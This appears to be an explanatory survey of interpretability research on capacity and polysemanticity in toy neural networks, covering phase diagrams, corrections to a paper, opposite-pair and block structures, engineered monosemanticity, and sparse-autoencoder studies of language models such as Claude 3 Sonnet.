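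The jump and the gradual region meet at a critical point, where k = 3 and all the importances are equal. There the marginal benefit of every feature is the same at every capacity, so any division that uses all three dimensions is optimal. "Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks" compares this to the physical phase transition between liquid water and vapour, whose boundary also ends at a critical point, beyond which one changes smoothly into the other. The paper notes that the analogy is incomplete, since the marginal benefit has kinks at the edges of the sharing region, and leaves open whether the model has anything like the scaling laws physicists find near critical points.

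The empirical diagram has the same general shape as the theoretical one, with a sharp change at mild sparsity and a gradual one at high sparsity. The solution describes the best possible weights, but Shi and colleagues point out that what a network learns also depends on whether training reaches them.

When k is below 3, training can get stuck even in the smallest version of the model. Take one neuron, k = 1.8, and two features with importances 1 and 2. The best network represents the more important feature, for a loss of 0.8. Suppose training instead reaches a network that represents only the less important one, for a loss of 3.2. Adding the other feature with a small squared length t reduces the loss from its missing square by 3.2t, but the interference adds 4t. Any small step therefore increases the loss, so gradient descent stays where it is.

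Scherlis and colleagues also warn against applying the threshold of 3 to other models without checking those models' assumptions. The threshold depends on the quadratic loss and on independent features with mean 0, and sparse features need not behave this way in general.

### Corrections to the paper

A forum reader found mistakes in the original paper's account of this model. They did not affect the conclusions, but the reader thought they would make the paper harder to follow. The formula for the network's output multiplied the input, which has N entries, by a feature's embedding vector, which has D. It should have used a neuron's weights instead. The text also suggested that the loss formula holds for features that are merely uncorrelated, but the proof relied on independence. One covariance used xᵢxⱼ instead of xᵢ².

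In the 2025 text, the output formula and the covariance are right, and the task description says that the features are independent and identically distributed. The next subsection still says that it places no further restrictions on the features beyond their means and covariances, which is true only when read together with the earlier assumption.

The appendices contain a few other slips. Appendix A, which derives the loss, uses D both for the matrix called M here and for the number of dimensions. Three lines of the derivation also give the bias term as 2bΣDᵢᵢ², but the entries should not be squared. The next line and the final formula for the loss are correct. Appendix E, on capacity as a squared correlation, has "(k − 1)" in most places where the symbol for a covariance should be.

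The marginal-benefit curves rise with capacity for dense features and fall for sparse ones. All of them are convex except at k = 3, where they are flat. The paper's discussion of the phase diagram describes the curves for dense features as convex in one sentence and concave in another.

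## Do the results hold in Anthropic's model and in language models?

Anthropic's model has to recover every feature separately, while Redwood's only has to predict one sum. To see how much this matters, Scherlis and colleagues trained both models with three activation functions: the quadratic one, ReLU, and GeLU, a smoothed version of ReLU. In Redwood's model, they changed the target to match the activation function, so a network with ReLU neurons had to predict a weighted sum of ReLUs. Each network had six features and either three or five dimensions.

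In both models, features share dimensions more as they become sparser. Redwood's model gave similar phase diagrams for all three activation functions and both widths, each with the shape derived for the quadratic case.

In Anthropic's model, the region where features share dimensions is wider than in Redwood's, and over much of it a feature's capacity stays close to 1/2 instead of rising steadily from 0 to 1. With three dimensions, a feature can still share even when it is orders of magnitude more important than any other. This did not happen with five dimensions or in Redwood's model. The three-dimensional result contradicts the paper's introduction, which states that in both models a much more important feature always gets its own dimension.

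### Opposite pairs and large blocks

Scherlis and his co-authors attribute the plateau at 1/2 to opposite pairs, which are blocks where two features share one dimension. They don't explain why a very important feature would stay in such a pair, but the two tasks suggest a reason.

When only one feature is present, overlap does no harm in the quadratic model, because the false terms are products of two features and so vanish. In Anthropic's model, the feature also affects the reading of every other feature whose vector overlaps with its own. The ReLU removes negative interference, but removing positive interference requires a negative bias, which also shrinks the correct readings. When features are very sparse, inputs with several features are rare, so it is better to avoid positive overlaps.

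By a standard result in geometry, D dimensions can hold at most 2D vectors without positive overlaps, and 2D vectors fit only as D pairs of opposite vectors, with the pairs perpendicular to each other. Six features in three dimensions therefore have to form three pairs. Six features in five dimensions need only one pair, which can consist of two unimportant features.

With three dimensions, giving one feature its own dimension leaves two for the other five. Either one of those five must be dropped or some must overlap positively. Both options cause errors even when only one feature is present, whereas a pair of features pointing in opposite directions causes errors only when both are present. Suppose one feature has importance V, the others have importance 1, and each is present with probability p and uniform between 0 and 1 when present. Keeping the important feature in a pair adds (V +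 1)p²/6 to the average loss, while dropping its partner adds about p/3. The pair is better until V reaches about 2/p, which is 200 at p = 0.01. Arranging the other five features as a pentagon would lower this threshold, but the threshold would still grow in proportion to 1/p.

This argument applies to ReLU networks with very sparse features. It explains opposite pairs, triangles and tetrahedra, but not pentagons or square antiprisms, which have too many features to avoid positive overlaps.

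Scherlis and colleagues offer a different explanation for the block sizes, based on the lengths of the embedding vectors. One large block ties these lengths to the capacities. This doesn't raise the loss in the quadratic model, because its best lengths follow the same rule. They conjecture that the loss in Anthropic's model may be lower with other lengths, which small blocks allow. They did prove that every arrangement that uses the full budget consists of blocks, and that one large block can achieve the lowest loss in the quadratic model.

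Scherlis et al. also report that their quadratic networks always had one large block of sharing features. The loss does not always require this, because it depends only on the features' lengths and capacities. For example, six equally important features give the same loss whether they share three dimensions as one block or split into three opposite pairs. But when importances differ, the capacities of a smaller group rarely add up to a whole number, as a separate block would require, so the sharing features usually have to form a single block.

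Neurons are easier to interpret when features form opposite pairs than when they form large blocks. After a suitable rotation, one neuron represents both features in a pair, whereas the features in a large block stay spread over many neurons.

### The budget in 3,200 networks

The allocation rule assumes that a network uses all its capacity. Ivanov and colleagues tested this in Anthropic's model by training 3,200 networks with 1,024 features each. They trained two networks for each combination of 32 widths, from 16 to 512 dimensions, and 50 levels of sparsity, from features always present to features absent 99 percent of the time.

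In all of these runs, the capacities added up to nearly the number of dimensions. The shortfalls were small, but larger at high sparsity, where a few features spread across several blocks. The block structure also implies that capacity should be proportional to squared length within each block. The runs fit this prediction most closely where features were less sparse and kept more cleanly to their blocks.

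This is good evidence that Anthropic's model uses its whole budget, but little evidence of how the model divides it. A network that gives some features a full dimension and ignores the rest also uses the whole budget. In this sweep all features had the same importance and sparsity, so nothing favoured one feature over another. Guo and colleagues came closer to testing the division. They varied the frequency of features, though not their importance, and found that more frequent features received larger shares. Ivanov and colleagues confirmed full use of the budget only in toy models.

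### Reducing polysemanticity by design

Because the two models had very different blocks, Scherlis and his co-authors suggested that a network's architecture might offer a way to control polysemanticity. Adam Jermyn, one of the co-authors, soon tried to produce monosemantic neurons deliberately. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) randomly projected 512 features into 64 dimensions and trained networks to recover them through a layer of neurons. On average, eight features were present at a time. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9 percent of its total response to the individual features.

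With 1,024 neurons, networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. In the network with the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, and five had two. These neurons had negative biases, which probably help suppress interference from other features.

The researchers therefore started all the biases near −1. At first no neuron responded to anything, which would have stopped training, so they let the biases decay slowly towards zero until neurons began to respond. They turned the decay off for the second half of training. This gave highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate they tried, with about the same loss as before. On a harder task that involved computing absolute values, the biases also had to decay more slowly.

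Adding neurons reduced the loss until there was one neuron per feature. Beyond that, extra neurons mainly made the network more monosemantic. Networks that started with negative biases had a slightly higher loss than the others at 256 to 512 neurons, and a slightly lower loss above 512. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively concluded that polysemanticity is a response to having too few neurons for the task.

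Wider layers need more computation, however. The researchers tried to offset this by removing connections at random, but removing even a modest number raised the loss so much that fully connected layers did better for the same amount of computation.

Sparsity also had the opposite effect from the one in Redwood's model. Neurons became more polysemantic as features became more frequent, and almost no monosemantic neurons remained once about 128 features were present at a time. The features in this experiment are compressed into 64 dimensions before they reach the network, so it can recover them accurately only if few are present together. Whether sparsity makes neurons more or less polysemantic therefore depends on the layer's input and what it has to compute.

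Later work has had more success with sparse connections. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Kong and colleagues split neurons into several with fewer connections each, keeping the total number of nonzero weights fixed. This reduced polysemanticity and improved accuracy on logical tasks, especially when many features had shared each neuron. It also improved image classifiers. Random splits worked nearly as well as chosen ones.

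In 2022, Elhage and colleagues had proposed mixture-of-experts models as another way to reduce superposition. These models run only some of their neurons on each input. If computation is the main constraint and idle neurons use almost none, a network could give each feature its own neuron and avoid interference. They therefore predicted less superposition in such models. Shi and his co-authors found no direct test of this prediction, and no method that reduces superposition without reducing what a model can do.

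### Polysemantic neurons without scarcity

Some of the networks with 1,024 neurons and 512 features were highly polysemantic, even though they had two neurons for every feature. A shortage of neurons can't explain this, and neither can a difference in loss, because the monosemantic networks had the same loss.

One possible cause is incidental polysemanticity, which Lecomte and colleagues studied. Random starting weights push features toward the same neuron even though other neurons are free. If 100 features each settled on one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five pairs would share a neuron. According to Shi and colleagues, Lecomte's study established this mechanism in simplified settings and also observed it in trained models.

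Capacities could help to tell whether features share a neuron by accident or because dimensions are scarce. When there are few enough features for each to have its own dimension, the highest possible total capacity equals the number of features. If two of them share a neuron by accident, each has a capacity of only 1/2, so the total falls below that maximum even though there is room for every feature. Under the scarcity explanation, features share dimensions because all the available capacity is in use.

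### Language models

Computing capacities in a language model requires knowing its features and their embedding vectors. A reader of the Redwood authors' forum announcement asked how to test the theory on networks trained on real data. They replied that the method could be applied one layer at a time, but that identifying the features was the main difficulty.

The reader proposed searching for features by looking for the directions with the most extreme marginal benefits. An author thought this worth trying but warned that the search might return a mixture of several features. Marginal benefit is not a linear function of the embedding vector, so a mixture could score higher than any real feature.

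Researchers now usually look for features with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations by adding up a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model released in March 2024. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million directions, on activations from halfway through the model.

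Most of the directions they found did not correspond to single neurons. They took a random sample of directions from the smallest dictionary and compared each one's activity with that of every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82 percent of the sample, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of at most 0.3. This is consistent with features being spread over many neurons, but perpendicular features rotated away from the neuron directions would give the same result.

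One of their results looks like an effect of the allocation rule. Whether a dictionary had a direction for a particular chemical element, city, animal or food depended strongly on how often the word appeared in the training data, and rare concepts often had none. But the cutoff depended on the size of the dictionary. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own direction when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of directions in use. The language model was the same each time, so the changing cutoff shows a limit of the dictionaries, not how the model divides its own dimensions.

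The largest dictionary was also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found directions for only about 60 percent of them. They point out that the model may represent a concept by combining several broader features.

Putting dictionary directions into the capacity formula would therefore give unreliable results. One San Francisco direction in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. If the eleven were nearly parallel and equally long, each would have a capacity of at most about 1/11, even though the language model had not changed.

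Accurate reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that a dictionary contains the right directions. Shi and colleagues cite a test by Korznikov and colleagues on artificial data with 3,200 known directions. In one version, the dictionary explained two thirds of the variance but recovered only three of the directions. In another, it recovered almost all of them.

A 2023 study by Gurnee and colleagues, discussed by Shi and his co-authors, provides indirect evidence of superposition in the Pythia family of language models. In early layers, single neurons responded to a particular compound word but also to unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three such neurons separated one compound word almost perfectly from the other word combinations tested. The researchers interpreted this as superposition, but they did not try to show that a layer had more features than neurons.

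A 2025 study by Liu and colleagues found that the loss of open language models falls roughly in inverse proportion to their width, as a toy model with strong superposition predicts. The researchers treated each vocabulary token as one feature and looked at the output layer, where the directions are known. They did not measure the intermediate layers.

The survey also covers a rough measure of how many features a trained network uses per neuron, from a 2025 paper by Bereska and colleagues. The measure is calculated from how evenly activity is spread over the directions of a sparse autoencoder, so it has the same problems as sparse autoencoders and doesn't give the capacity of individual features.

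A direct test for superposition would start with a list of features known to matter in some layer, then count how many can be read back to a stated accuracy. Finding more of these features than the layer has dimensions would demonstrate superposition. Shi and colleagues, writing in September 2026, found no such count for any trained network in their survey. Testing the allocation rule would also require measuring how much the model's loss depends on each feature, because capacities describe only how a layer stores its features.
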